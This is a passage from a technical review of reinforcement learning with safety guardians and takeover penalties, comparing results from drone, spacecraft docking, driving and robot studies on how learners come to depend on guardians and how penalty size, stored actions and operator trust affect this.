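Without a takeover penalty, a learner approaching a lorry gets the same reward for full throttle as for braking, because the guardian brakes if the learner doesn't. The learner has no reason to learn to brake, and it will hit the lorry when the guardian is gone. A constant penalty separates accepted actions from rejected ones, but it is the same for every rejected action, so a learner at full throttle gets no signal that easing off is an improvement. A penalty based on the square of the guardian's correction provides that signal, but it is almost flat near the limit of what the guardian accepts, so a slightly unsafe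 habit is penalised very little.

In principle, such a penalty need not reduce guarded performance, however large it is. If the best guarded policy itself proposed the actions that the guardian would execute, the car would drive exactly as before, with no takeovers and so no penalties. In the earlier worked example, by contrast, even a skilled driver had 10 unavoidable takeovers, and the penalty had to lie between 1 and 30. The argument holds only if the guardian accepts its own corrections and the learner can see enough to reproduce them. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, likewise reason that an optimal policy would never propose an action that the filter has to correct. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) presents a proof that the filter itself need not lower the best achievable performance.

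Random exploration during training can incur penalties even when the best noiseless policy would incur none. If the best action lies exactly at the limit and exploration adds noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, half of the proposals overshoot, and the expected squared correction is $\sigma^2/2$. With $\sigma=0.2$, that is 0.02 per step. The resulting penalty is negligible at a weight of 1, but a weight of 100 subtracts 2 points per step, which may be more than a step of driving earns. The learner then does better by keeping well away from the limit or avoiding situations in which the limit is close, so a large penalty can make it overly cautious.

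### Run-time assurance with the guardian on and off

*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) trained 880 policies to test whether learners come to depend on a rule-based guardian. The study used ten random seeds per configuration and tested every final policy in 100 episodes with the guardian and 100 without it. It used the on-policy algorithm proximal policy optimization (PPO) and the off-policy algorithm soft actor-critic (SAC).

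The simplest task, balancing a pendulum, cannot show whether a penalty reduces dependence on the guardian, because policies trained without the penalty almost never needed a takeover. SAC policies trained with the guardian but no penalty averaged 0.04 takeover steps per 200-step episode, and penalized ones had none. PPO policies had none with or without the penalty.

The more informative task was docking a spacecraft, in two or three dimensions. The craft starts 100 to 150 metres from its target and has to come within 20 metres at less than 0.2 metres per second. The guardian enforces a speed limit that tightens as the craft approaches. Hamilton and colleagues tried backup and correcting guardians, each in two versions. The "explicit" version uses a set of safe states defined in advance, while the "implicit" version predicts whether a backup controller could still keep the craft safe.

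The table gives the PPO results, with the unpunished policies before each slash and the punished ones after it.

| Task and guardian | Takeover steps per episode | Success, guardian on | Success, guardian off | Violations per episode, guardian off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, explicit backup | 242 / 1 | 0.85 / 0.88 | 0.83 / 0.89 | 155 / 1 |
| 2D, implicit backup | 137 / 108 | 0.92 / 0.73 | 0.34 / 0.46 | 148 / 148 |
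| 2D, explicit correction | 288 / 199 | 0.96 / 0.93 | 0.23 / 0.80 | 127 / 153 |
| 2D, implicit correction | 290 / 205 | 0.96 / 0.95 | 0.19 / 0.77 | 115 / 156 |
| 3D, explicit backup | 149 / 0 | 0.60 / 0.94 | 0.55 / 0.93 | 134 / 1 |
| 3D, implicit backup | 153 / 0 | 0.50 / 0.89 | 0.44 / 0.92 | 152 / 1 |
| 3D, explicit correction | 296 / 65 | 0.68 / 0.89 | 0.54 / 0.89 | 133 / 6 |
| 3D, implicit correction | 727 / 727 | 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 90 / 78 |

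Several unpunished policies clearly depended on the guardian. With the correcting guardians in two dimensions, unpunished policies docked in 96 per cent of episodes under supervision but in about 20 per cent alone. Punishment reduced takeovers and raised unguarded success in seven of the eight rows. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a guardian always risks dependence and that punishment makes it less likely.

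Success rates can hide a policy's dependence on the guardian. In the first row, the policies trained without a penalty had relied on the guardian to brake. Without it, they docked almost as often, but they broke the safety rules in 155 steps per episode, compared with about one for the policies trained with a penalty.

In the last row, the guardian overrode almost every step. No proposal could avoid a takeover, as with EGPO at its strictest setting, and policies trained with a penalty learned no more than those trained without one.

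#### What the punishment consisted of

In the docking task, Hamilton and colleagues penalised speeding as well as takeover. They subtracted 0.001 for each step of takeover and at least 0.1 for each step above the speed limit. Since the craft earned 0.0125 for every metre of approach, a step of takeover cancelled the reward for 8 centimetres of approach, and a step of speeding cancelled the reward for at least 8 metres.

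The test returns include both penalties for all policies, so they roughly indicate where each applied. A successful docking earns about 2.3 points before penalties. With the explicit backup guardian in two dimensions, the unpunished policies scored −22.5 with 242 takeover steps, a loss of about 0.1 per takeover step. Takeovers and speeding must have largely coincided, and punishing these policies nearly eliminated both.

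With the implicit backup guardian in two dimensions, the unpunished policies scored 2.0 despite 137 takeover steps, so they can hardly have been penalized for speeding. The punishment was therefore in effect only the 0.001 per takeover step. It cut takeovers by about a fifth and left the unguarded violations at 148. The results with the correcting guardians fit the same pattern. Punishment almost eliminated the speeding penalties, but the learner kept about 200 takeover steps per episode, for which the total penalty was only 0.2 points.

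This suggests that 0.001 was too small to matter. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the punishment's size to future work, and comparing different guardians does not replace a proper sweep of punishment sizes. Much of the improvement may come from penalising speeding directly. Policies trained without a guardian but punished for violations also did well, and Hamilton and colleagues rank this approach above training with both a guardian and a punishment. They recommend using both when training itself has to be safe.

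For each kind of guardian, Hamilton and colleagues also retrained the policies that had no guardian but were punished for violations, so the two-dimensional task has four sets of ten runs of what appears to be the same experiment. Average unguarded success ranged from 0.68 to 0.93 across those sets. A difference of 0.1 between two rows therefore means little, but a fall from 0.96 to 0.19 is much too large to be explained by this variation.

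#### Slower docking

The punished policies also flew more slowly. With the explicit backup guardian in two dimensions, docking episodes lasted 710 steps on average with punishment and 349 without it. Much of this difference comes from obeying the speed limit. But the unpunished policies under the implicit backup guardian finished in 483 steps with almost no speeding, because the guardian kept them just within the limit, so the punished policies took almost 50% longer than the limit required. This didn't affect their success rate because an episode could last 1,000 steps, but some episodes would have failed under a tighter deadline.

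The punished SAC policies learned to be cautious but not to dock. With the explicit backup guardian in two dimensions, punishment cut their takeover steps from 148 to 25 per episode and their unguarded violations from 398 to 59. They would look successful if judged by those two measures alone, but they almost never docked and spent nearly the full 1,000 steps in flight. The unpunished SAC policies docked in less than 4 per cent of episodes, so the punishment didn't cause the failure. Hamilton and colleagues attribute SAC's difficulties partly to a reward designed for PPO.

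### Which action the program stores

Krasowski and colleagues compared four ways of recording a step in which the guardian replaced the policy's proposed action. The training program can store the proposed action with the reward that followed, the same record with a penalty subtracted from the reward, the executed action, or both the penalised proposal and the executed action. They tested these methods on a pendulum and a simulated drone that has to hover in place, using five algorithms, ten seeds and guardians that always kept the system safe.

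The table gives drone results for four of the algorithms, tested with the guardian on. Each cell gives the takeover rate, followed by the average reward in brackets. Rewards nearer zero are better. TD3 is off-policy, like SAC. Krasowski and colleagues didn't test storing the executed action with the backup controller as guardian.

| Algorithm and replacement | Proposal stored | Proposal stored with penalty | Executed action stored |
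|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (continuous), random safe action | 23% (−0.39) | 10% (−0.28) | 86% (−0.43) |
| PPO (discrete), random safe action | 2% (−0.13) | 0% (−0.11) | 82% (−0.42) |
| TD3, random safe action | 12% (−0.19) | 13% (−0.21) | 7% (−0.18) |
| SAC, random safe action | 5% (−0.15) | 5% (−0.15) | 5% (−0.15) |
| PPO (continuous), backup controller | 27% (−0.27) | 8% (−0.31) | – |
| PPO (discrete), backup controller | 41% (−0.34) | 1% (−0.19) | – |
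| TD3, backup controller | 5% (−0.26) | 5% (−0.20) | – |
| SAC, backup controller | 17% (−0.21) | 4% (−0.17) | – |

Storing the proposal with a penalty gave the best performance and the fewest takeovers on average across all five algorithms. Most of the advantage came from PPO. The penalty barely changed the takeover rate for TD3, and it mattered for SAC only with the backup controller.

Storing the executed actions made PPO fail, because PPO assumes that recorded actions came from its current policy, and the guardian's replacements didn't. Hamilton and colleagues saw the same failure in docking, where PPO policies trained on the corrected actions docked in at most 3 per cent of episodes. Off-policy algorithms such as TD3 don't make this assumption, and TD3 did slightly better with executed actions than with proposed ones. This is consistent with Langlois and Everitt's analysis, in which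 recording executed actions lets the learner pick up the guardian's manoeuvre.

The penalty may have helped more with the backup controller because that controller is a better replacement. It reliably brings the drone back to safety, while a random safe action does so less well, so the agent gains more from being overridden by the controller. Without a penalty, discrete PPO was overridden in 41 per cent of steps with the backup controller but only 2 per cent with random replacement, and SAC in 17 and 5 per cent. This explanation is tentative because TD3 showed the opposite pattern.

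Krasowski and colleagues used a constant penalty and didn't report a sweep of its size. They found that even this simple penalty helped, but warned that other tasks might need careful tuning or might let the learner exploit the penalty. They didn't test the guarded policies with the guardian removed. At a takeover rate of 1 per cent, removing it would probably change little in most steps, but a single uncorrected action can crash a drone.

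### Sweeping the penalty weight

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues varied the penalty weight directly and tested each policy with and without the guardian. Their learner, trained with PPO, flies a simulated drone around a figure of eight in five seconds. The guardian is a *model predictive safety filter*. At each step it searches for the smallest change to the drone's four thrusts that leaves a safe path over the next 20 steps (0.4 seconds).

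The task is difficult because the reference path extends slightly beyond the permitted area. The task reward therefore pulls the learner over the boundary, while the guardian holds it back. The learner's reward at each step is

$$r-\alpha\,\lVert a_L-a_G\rVert^2,$$

where $r$ is at most 1 and falls as the drone strays from the reference path. The program stores the learner's proposal, so the penalty falls on the action that caused the correction. All policies except the one in the last row trained with the filter, and each setting had five training runs. The highest possible return is 250, and the reported returns leave out the penalty.

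| Penalty weight $\alpha$ | Return with the guardian | Return without the guardian | Jerkiness of control with the guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 ± 13.8 | 11.2 ± 15.7 | 9.4 |
| 1 | 214.1 ± 14.0 | 31.2 ± 44.8 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 210.7 ± 14.0 | 210.7 ± 50.0 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 202.4 ± 13.4 | 202.3 ± 19.1 | 3.0 |
| No filter or penalty in training | 200.2 ± 17.1 | 222.1 ± 13.7 | 16.4 |

This is the clearest evidence on penalty size from any rule-based guardian discussed here. At penalty weights of 0.1 and 1, the policies flew well under the guardian but almost completely failed without it. At 10, the average return was the same with and without the guardian. With the guardian on, returns at the four weights differed by less than the reported spreads. Tuning the weight by guarded performance alone would select 1, even though that policy couldn't fly by itself.

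The policies became more independent of the guardian with little loss of guarded return. Raising the weight from 1 to 10 lowered that return by 1.6 per cent, and raising it to 100 lowered it by 5.5 per cent. The fall in jerkiness fits a more cautious style of flying. The lower return at 100 does too, but the spread is too large to be sure that the return really fell. Without the guardian, the spread was smaller at a weight of 100 than at 10 (19 against 50), so the higher weight may produce independence more reliably.

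Small weights evidently didn't eliminate corrections, although in theory any positive weight should have. One likely reason is that the penalty was too small to stand out from the noise in training. For example, if each of the four thrusts needed a correction of 0.05, the sum of the squares would be 0.01. The penalty per step would then be 0.001 at the lowest weight, 0.01 and 0.1 at the middle ones, and 1 at the highest, while the task reward was at most 1. These figures depend on the units of the action, so the weight of 10 can't simply be copied to a car.

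Even the policies trained with the higher weights could fly without the filter only by violating the constraints. All the policies did so once it was removed, although larger weights reduced the number of violations. Without the filter, a drone can also follow the reference path outside the permitted area, which raises its return. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues advise keeping the filter after training, and they aimed for good performance with it rather than without it. They don't report how often the filter corrected each policy, so performance is the sweep's only evidence that reliance on the filter fell.

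Their comparison policies trained without the filter and received a fixed penalty for breaking a constraint instead of a penalty for corrections. These policies violated constraints in 67 to 78 per cent of training steps, compared with about 0.2 per cent under the filter. They also failed to learn when the penalty exceeded 1. The filtered policies learned across a thousandfold range of penalty weights, which is consistent with the argument that they can avoid the penalty without giving up the task. However, the two kinds of penalty have different units, so their ranges aren't directly comparable.

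Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also flew a real drone of the same model, using policies trained in a separate simulation. With the filter, the returns were 314 at a weight of 0.1, 316 at 1 and 306 at 10, out of a possible 375. The weight again had little effect on performance with the filter. They report no comparable flights without it, so they showed the sharp change in reliance only in simulation.

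#### Changing the reward around a fixed penalty

A penalty's effective size also depends on the task reward. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) deducted 100 points for every override and varied another part of the reward. Their learner balances a pendulum, a pole on a cart or a drone, and decides at each update how long to wait before the next one. Longer waits reduce communication but make a loss of control more likely. The guardian predicts the next state and, if it would be unsafe, switches to a backup controller with the shortest wait.

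The weight on long waits ranged from 0.25 to 16. The penalty for one override equaled the largest possible waiting bonus over 400 steps at the lowest weight and over about 6 steps at the highest. Changing the weight therefore varied the penalty relative to the waiting bonus, but the learner also earned points for stability.

At low weights, the policies settled near the shortest wait, which is the timid choice. The penalty may have caused this, but the small bonus for waiting longer would be enough to explain it. At high weights, policies trained with the off-policy algorithm DQN sometimes waited too long and triggered sustained takeovers. The guardian never overrode the SAC policies in any of the three tasks at any weight, and they still learned to wait much longer than the baseline, a classical control rule. Because the guardian never acted, these SAC policies would have performed the same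 in those tests without it.

PPO did badly on the pendulum with the same penalty. At every penalty weight, it either settled on the shortest wait or kept triggering the guardian. Haroon and colleagues think off-policy algorithms do better because they can replay rare, heavily penalised events. Hamilton and colleagues found the opposite in docking, where PPO benefited more from the guardian than SAC did. Neither result justifies preferring one type of algorithm in general, but a penalty tuned for one algorithm may fail with another.

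### From drones to traffic

Rule-based guardians are also common in driving research. Krasowski and colleagues' survey lists 47 papers on reinforcement learning with safety guarantees, 18 of which involve driving. The driving papers treat corrected actions differently. Könighofer and colleagues penalised overrides in an adaptive cruise controller. In simulated highway driving, Shao and colleagues stored the policy's proposed action without a penalty. Cheng and colleagues stored the corrected action in a car-following task, and Wang proposed a penalty that grows with the size of the correction.

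The survey records these choices but doesn't compare penalty weights, takeover rates or driving speeds across the papers, so it can't show at what penalty weight a driving policy would make the jump that the drone made between 1 and 10. A designer would have to look for the jump by testing policies in a simulator without the guardian, since it barely showed in the drone's return with the guardian active.

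Traffic also makes it harder to design a rule that a good driver can satisfy. Krasowski and colleagues warn that an overly conservative safety check could leave a car with only trivial options, such as standing at the roadside forever. Under such a check, the learner comes to accept those options sooner when the penalty is larger.

The same problem arises when the rule depends on the car's position instead of its proposed action. Suppose a guardian takes over whenever another vehicle is within 10 metres, and even a perfect motorway merge keeps the car that close for 8 steps. If merging is worth 40 points, a penalty of more than 5 points per step makes it best never to merge.

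A guardian that checks actions avoids this, because the learner can adjust its own speed during the merge without a penalty. If the rule has to depend on position, the penalty can grow with the difference between the learner's action and the guardian's, as it does in HACO. A learner that proposes the same action as the guardian can then still merge without a penalty.

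## Trials on real vehicles and robots

### A campus vehicle trained from takeovers

Most experiments with takeover penalties have used simulators, where an error the guardian misses does no harm. In October 2025, *From Learning to Mastery* reported training a driving policy directly on a real ground vehicle on the campus roads of Tianjin University. A human driver acted as the guardian and could take over with a mode switch, the steering wheel or the pedals.

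The method, H-DSAC, keeps PVP's labels of $+1$ and $-1$, but its critic estimates a bell curve of possible returns for each action, with a mean $Q$ and a spread $\sigma$. For the human's action, training minimises

$$\frac{\big(1-Q(s,a_G)\big)^2}{2\,\sigma(s,a_G)^2}+\log\sigma(s,a_G),$$

and for the rejected action it uses the same formula with $-1$ as the target. (The printed gradient for the rejected action starts from $+1$, which would reinforce the mistake. This must be a misprint.)

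Each label pulls on the mean with a force equal to the error divided by $\sigma^2$. An error of 0.5 gives a pull of 0.5 when the spread is 1, and 12.5 when the spread is 0.2. This should help with an inconsistent guardian. If the driver carries out an overtake half the time and blocks it the other half, the labels alone would give the overtake a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, and no single takeover would change its value much. Where the labels agree, the spread shrinks and each label has a larger effect on the mean. But the spread affects only how the critic learns. The policy maximises the mean plus a bonus for randomness, so it doesn't avoid an action just because its returns are uncertain.

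The learner received its speed, its position and heading in the lane, 240 distances to nearby obstacles, the next 30 checkpoints and an instruction such as "turn left". Training ran for 100,000 steps at ten steps a second and was not divided into episodes. That takes about 2.8 hours, although the paper reports about two. The times below assume ten steps a second.

| Training steps | Time | Takeovers and driving |
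|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10,000 | First 17 minutes | Frequent takeovers, almost random driving |
| 10,000 to 40,000 | Up to 67 minutes | Fewer takeovers, straight driving at an uneven speed |
| About 50,000 | 83 minutes | Temporary rise as pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles appear |
| 60,000 | 100 minutes | Falling again |
| 80,000 | 133 minutes | Completes the training route without a takeover |

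In testing, the vehicle completed the training route, where it stopped for a crossing pedestrian and made a sharp turn. On a route it had not trained on, it steered around an obstacle, passed a stationary vehicle and crossed a busy junction. The paper doesn't report the number of test drives, a success rate or results for another method on the same vehicle. The trial shows that a policy can learn to drive on a real road from takeovers in an afternoon, but not how much the $-1$ labels contributed, because no run on the vehicle omitted them.

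### PVP on two small robots

*Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* has much better test data, although its machines are smaller. It trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot, with a person holding a joystick as guardian. The method, PVP4Real, keeps PVP's labels and also trains the policy to imitate the human during takeovers, by minimising

$$-Q(s,\pi(s))-I\log\pi(a_G\mid s).$$

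The second term moves the policy towards a correction straight away, even if the critic has not learned anything useful. That matters because the run was very short: training took 2,000 steps at five steps a second, or about seven minutes of supervision, and finished within 15 minutes including overheads.

In one task, the delivery robot had to travel along a corridor using only colour and depth images, avoiding obstacles and people. In the other, both robots had to follow a person at a distance of about four metres. Each trained policy drove alone in 20 trials of every sub-task. The comparison policy imitated about 2,000 steps of human driving. The table gives some of the success rates.

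| Robot and sub-task | Imitation only | PVP4Real |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot, moving straight | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Delivery robot, static obstacles | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Delivery robot, moving people | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Delivery robot, emergency stop | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Delivery robot, followed person stops suddenly | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| Four-legged robot, followed person stops suddenly | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Four-legged robot, followed person turns sharply | 0.00 | 1.00 |

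PVP4Real did better with fewer human actions, as some of its 2,000 training steps were the learner's own driving. The sharp turn never occurred during its training. But the imitation policy lacked practice and temporal-difference learning as well as the $-1$ labels, so these results can't isolate the labels' effect either. HG-DAgger on the same robots would have been a closer comparison.

The corridor tests are relevant to the problem of the parked car because a robot that got stuck failed the trial. The imitation policy had no takeover penalty, yet it tended to get stuck, for instance facing a wall, and made emergency stops for no reason. PVP4Real moved down the empty corridor in all 20 trials. So standing still isn't always a sign of an excessive penalty, and PVP's labels didn't cause it in these trials.

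The PVP4Real paper reports no takeover curve for the robots. In its runs in the MetaDrive simulator, PVP4Real needed less help than PVP. The guardian in those runs was a trained policy with a fixed threshold, so an operator's changing habits can't explain the difference. RLIF learned its two robot-arm tasks from a person's takeovers in a similarly short time, which is further evidence that the approach works on real machines, at least for short tasks.

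### Learning from takeovers without charging for them

Some recent driving systems use takeovers mainly as a source of good examples. *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) starts with a policy trained by imitation to drive from camera images. A rule-based guardian with perfect knowledge of the simulated scene runs alongside the policy. The guardian takes over for two seconds when it predicts a collision, or when its steering differs from the policy's by more than 0.2.

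Training first imitates the guardian's actions during these takeovers. It then makes the guardian's actions more likely relative to less preferred ones, using pairs that the program builds from the policy's latest predictions. Neither stage uses a reward, so the policy cannot earn reward by causing takeovers. The second stage is still a takeover penalty in the broad sense, because it makes the policy's alternative actions less likely.

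On Bench2Drive, a set of driving tests in CARLA, TakeAD scored 12.5 per cent higher than the previous best method. The number of takeover samples fell from 8,596 in the first round to 6,106 in the second, then stayed between about 5,800 and 6,400 for three more rounds. If the routes stayed the same, the initial 29 per cent fall was due to the learner, since the guardian's rule never changed. Some of the remaining takeovers may be harmless, because the steering threshold also triggers a takeover when the learner chooses a different but safe path.

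Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Human Driving*, take a different approach to reliance. A person corrects the car with a keyboard. A network learns to imitate the corrections and also to predict the probability $P$ that a takeover is needed. The finished system then drives with a blend of two policies:

$$\pi(s)=P(s)\,\pi_{\text{human}}(s)+\big(1-P(s)\big)\,\pi_{\text{base}}(s).$$

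The system therefore still includes an imitation of the guardian. Running it without the human guardian doesn't test the base policy alone, because the imitation still drives part of the time. That may not matter to a passenger, but the result is weak evidence of whether the base policy has become less reliant on the guardian.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on three existing driving systems. It raised the driving score of the best one, LMDrive, from 27.0 to 35.6 on long routes. The violation score, where higher is better, worsened for all three systems on these routes (from 0.724 to 0.650 for LMDrive), although the abstract claims a reduction in traffic violations. The cars completed more of each route, which gave them more chances to break a rule. The violation score improved on the shorter routes.

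The paper varied the amount of human driving, though it has no takeover curve. With at most 1,500 frames of human driving, the long-route score was 26.5, slightly below the score with no help. The score rose to 30.7 with a cap of 3,000 frames, 33.9 with 4,500, and 35.6 with no cap. A method like this needs a reasonable number of takeovers, and a guardian who held back to keep the takeover rate low would slow its learning. Driving experience made little difference, as inexperienced drivers produced a score of 34.5.

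Both of these systems have driven only in CARLA. *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also reports its results from simulators, MetaDrive and CARLA. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that sensor noise and communication delays could disrupt their method on a real road. A delay would shift the corrections to later states, so the network would learn to steer late.

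### Counting takeovers or counting time

A takeover penalty needs a unit, and two obvious units can move in opposite directions. In *AURA*, Ma, He and colleagues (2026) studied how much human help a pavement robot needs. They ran navigation models on recorded video, with an automatic judge deciding at each frame whether a person would have to step in. They then assumed each takeover lasted 0.2, 1, 2 or 3 seconds.

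AURA measured human effort but did not penalise the learner. The last column of the table below applies a hypothetical penalty to the published figures for CityWalker, one of the models compared. The penalty is 1 for every step under human control, at five steps a second. With a penalty of 1 for each start of human control instead, the total would equal the number of takeovers.

| Assumed length of a takeover | Takeovers per 1,000 seconds | Time under human control | Total charge at 1 per step |
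|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 978 | 19.6% | 980 |
| 1 second | 404 | 40.3% | 2,015 |
| 2 seconds | 276 | 54.5% | 2,725 |
| 3 seconds | 207 | 60.7% | 3,035 |

Every row uses the same model and video. As takeovers get longer, the onset penalty falls by 79 per cent, because each takeover covers several moments at which the judge would otherwise have called for another. The per-step penalty triples.

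The two penalties would therefore encourage different behavior. A penalty applied only at the onset of a takeover gives the learner no reason to regain control once the takeover has begun. A per-step penalty does, but it also penalizes the learner when the guardian is slow to return control. If every takeover has the same length, as in TakeAD, the two penalties are proportional apart from discounting, and the choice between them matters much less.

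AURA's headline result shows how easily the number of takeovers can be confused with the number of steps under human control. Its model can accept written instructions in place of manual steering, and according to the abstract, shared control reduces the frequency of takeovers by more than 44 per cent. With two-second takeovers, that figure matches the fall in steps under human control, from 1.122 to 0.624 per second, when the person gave written instructions. The number of separate takeovers rose by 47 per cent, from 0.116 to 0.170 per second. A penalty applied at the start of each takeover would therefore have been higher with written instructions, even though they saved the operator time.

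Ma and colleagues also tested a wheeled robot on 16 pavement routes totalling about 2.8 kilometres. An operator controlled the robot for 1.73 per cent of the time with AURA, compared with 14.56 per cent with CityWalker. Both models had finished training, so the takeovers didn't enter any loss. The robot completed every route with human help, so there was no test without a guardian. The paper also reports 17 emergency interventions per 100 metres for AURA. At walking speed, with the operator in control for 1.73 per cent of the time, each intervention would last about a tenth of a second or less, so one of the two figures probably uses a different unit from the one stated.

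### A guardian that changes during training

The guardians in most simulated experiments follow a fixed rule. *UniIntervene++*, from October 2026, replaces the rule with a scheduler that learns during training when to take over and when to return control. The trials use a robot arm that performs five tasks, such as inserting a USB plug and folding a towel. The scheduler repeatedly chooses among the learner, a controller that steers the arm back to a demonstrated path, and a program that plans the task from estimated object positions. A person remains available for emergencies.

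The scheduler pays for takeovers, and the learner doesn't. After an option has run for $k$ steps, the scheduler's reward is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\gamma^j r_{t+j}-c_{\text{call}}-c_{\text{dur}}\min\!\left(\frac{k}{K},1\right).$$

The call cost $c_{\text{call}}$ applies only when the scheduler chooses one of the two kinds of assistance, and $K$ is a reference length. The formula combines this cost for starting assistance with a cost for duration. According to the paper, the costs discourage prolonged assistance, but in the printed formula the duration cost also applies while the learner is in control, so only the call cost favours leaving the learner in control.

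A scheduler that finds a reliable assistant early might never detect that the learner has improved. *UniIntervene++* therefore reserves periods, or probes, in which the learner must work without automated assistance. The learner passes a probe if it completes the task or makes enough progress along the demonstrated path without straying too far. The probes get longer after several passes in a row and shorter if the learner strays or causes a safety problem. They serve as small tests of the learner's reliance on assistance during training, although a person can still interrupt them.

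Training took between 29 and 131 minutes per task. The final success rate averaged 89.67 per cent over 60 test episodes per task, against 83.67 per cent for HIL-SERL, in which a person supplies all the corrections. The person controlled the arm for 0.77 per cent of training steps, down from 54.03 per cent with HIL-SERL. The method saved this labour by handing the work to automated assistance, and people and automated assistance together still controlled the arm for 56.04 per cent of steps.

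On the ring-transfer task, the learner's share of control rose from 36 to 91 per cent as its success rate, measured separately, rose from zero to 88 per cent. The longer probe periods must have contributed to the rise in control, because they force the scheduler to choose the learner, so the rise in success is better evidence that the learner needed less help. *UniIntervene++* doesn't isolate the effect of the probes. A scheduler that kept the probes but otherwise chose at random with fixed odds reached 75 per cent on this task.

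With a changing guardian, the same action can lead to a takeover at one time and not at another, because the standard is not fixed. Suppose the scheduler predicts that assistance will succeed 80 per cent of the time and subtracts a penalty of 0.1 for calling it. It then takes over when it predicts that the learner will succeed less than 70 per cent of the time. The learner loses control when that estimate is 20 per cent and keeps it when the estimate is 75 per cent, possibly in the same position and with the same next movement. If the designer raises the penalty to 0.3, the threshold drops to 50 per cent and takeovers fall without any improvement in the learner.

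A changing guardian would cause problems for a penalty on the learner. A replay buffer keeps old takeovers, and an early one may have happened only because the learner was weak at the time. Replaying it later with its original penalty would discourage an action that the current guardian accepts. The program could recalculate old penalties with the latest scheduler, but this would take extra computation. *UniIntervene++* avoids the problem by leaving the learner's objective unchanged, so a takeover adds corrections to the training data but no penalty.

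### Learning, trust and fatigue

A human guardian's threshold for taking over also changes, and it can't be read from code as a programmed guardian's can. An operator may wait longer to step in after watching the car recover several times, or may be tired after watching it for two hours. Both effects make takeovers less frequent over time, and none of these trials measured either.

Write $b$ for the share of steps in which the learner proposes something bad, $m$ for the guardian's rate of missed errors and $f$ for the rate of false alarms. The takeover rate is then

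$$b(1-m)+(1-b)f.$$

The figures in this example are invented.

| Situation | $b$ | $m$ | $f$ | Takeover rate | Bad actions that the car executes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 30.5% | 3% of steps |
| The learner improves | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 13.5% | 1% of steps |
| The operator intervenes less | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 13.4% | 18% of steps |

The last two rows have almost the same takeover rate, but one car has become safer and the other much more dangerous. The lenient operator also weakens any takeover penalty. The penalty's effective size, $\lambda(1-f-m)$, drops from 85 to 38 per cent of its nominal size, so the learner gets less correction when the operator lets more of its mistakes through.

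Growing trust can help the learner. If the operator stops reacting to harmless behaviour, $f$ falls, $m$ stays low, and the learner gets a cleaner signal. *UniIntervene++* describes an earlier system, Sirius, as treating takeovers partly as evidence of human trust and using that evidence to weight the training data. This approach seems reasonable as long as the operator's trust follows the robot's ability.

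The campus vehicle's takeover rate rose again after about 80 minutes, when pedestrians and cyclists appeared, so the driver was still watching and willing to intervene. This suggests, indirectly, that the policy had learned. The later drives without takeovers and the tests on two routes suggest the same. But the driver may have come to tolerate smaller faults, such as the uneven speed, which would produce the same curve. PVP4Real's seven minutes of supervision left little time for fatigue, though a supervisor can come to trust a policy in a few minutes.

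Regular tests without a guardian are the most direct check, but they may be too dangerous on a public road early in training. Instead, a fixed rule could monitor the driving alongside the human without intervening, as TakeAD's guardian does before it takes over, and count how often it would have intervened. If the human's takeovers fall but the rule's count doesn't, the human has probably become less inclined to take over.

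Researchers could also bring back an early version of the learner late in a session, without telling the operator, and have it drive the same stretch of road. If it triggers fewer takeovers than it did the first time, the operator has become more lenient. Repeating the comparison after a night's rest would help show why, because fatigue should have worn off by then and trust might not have.
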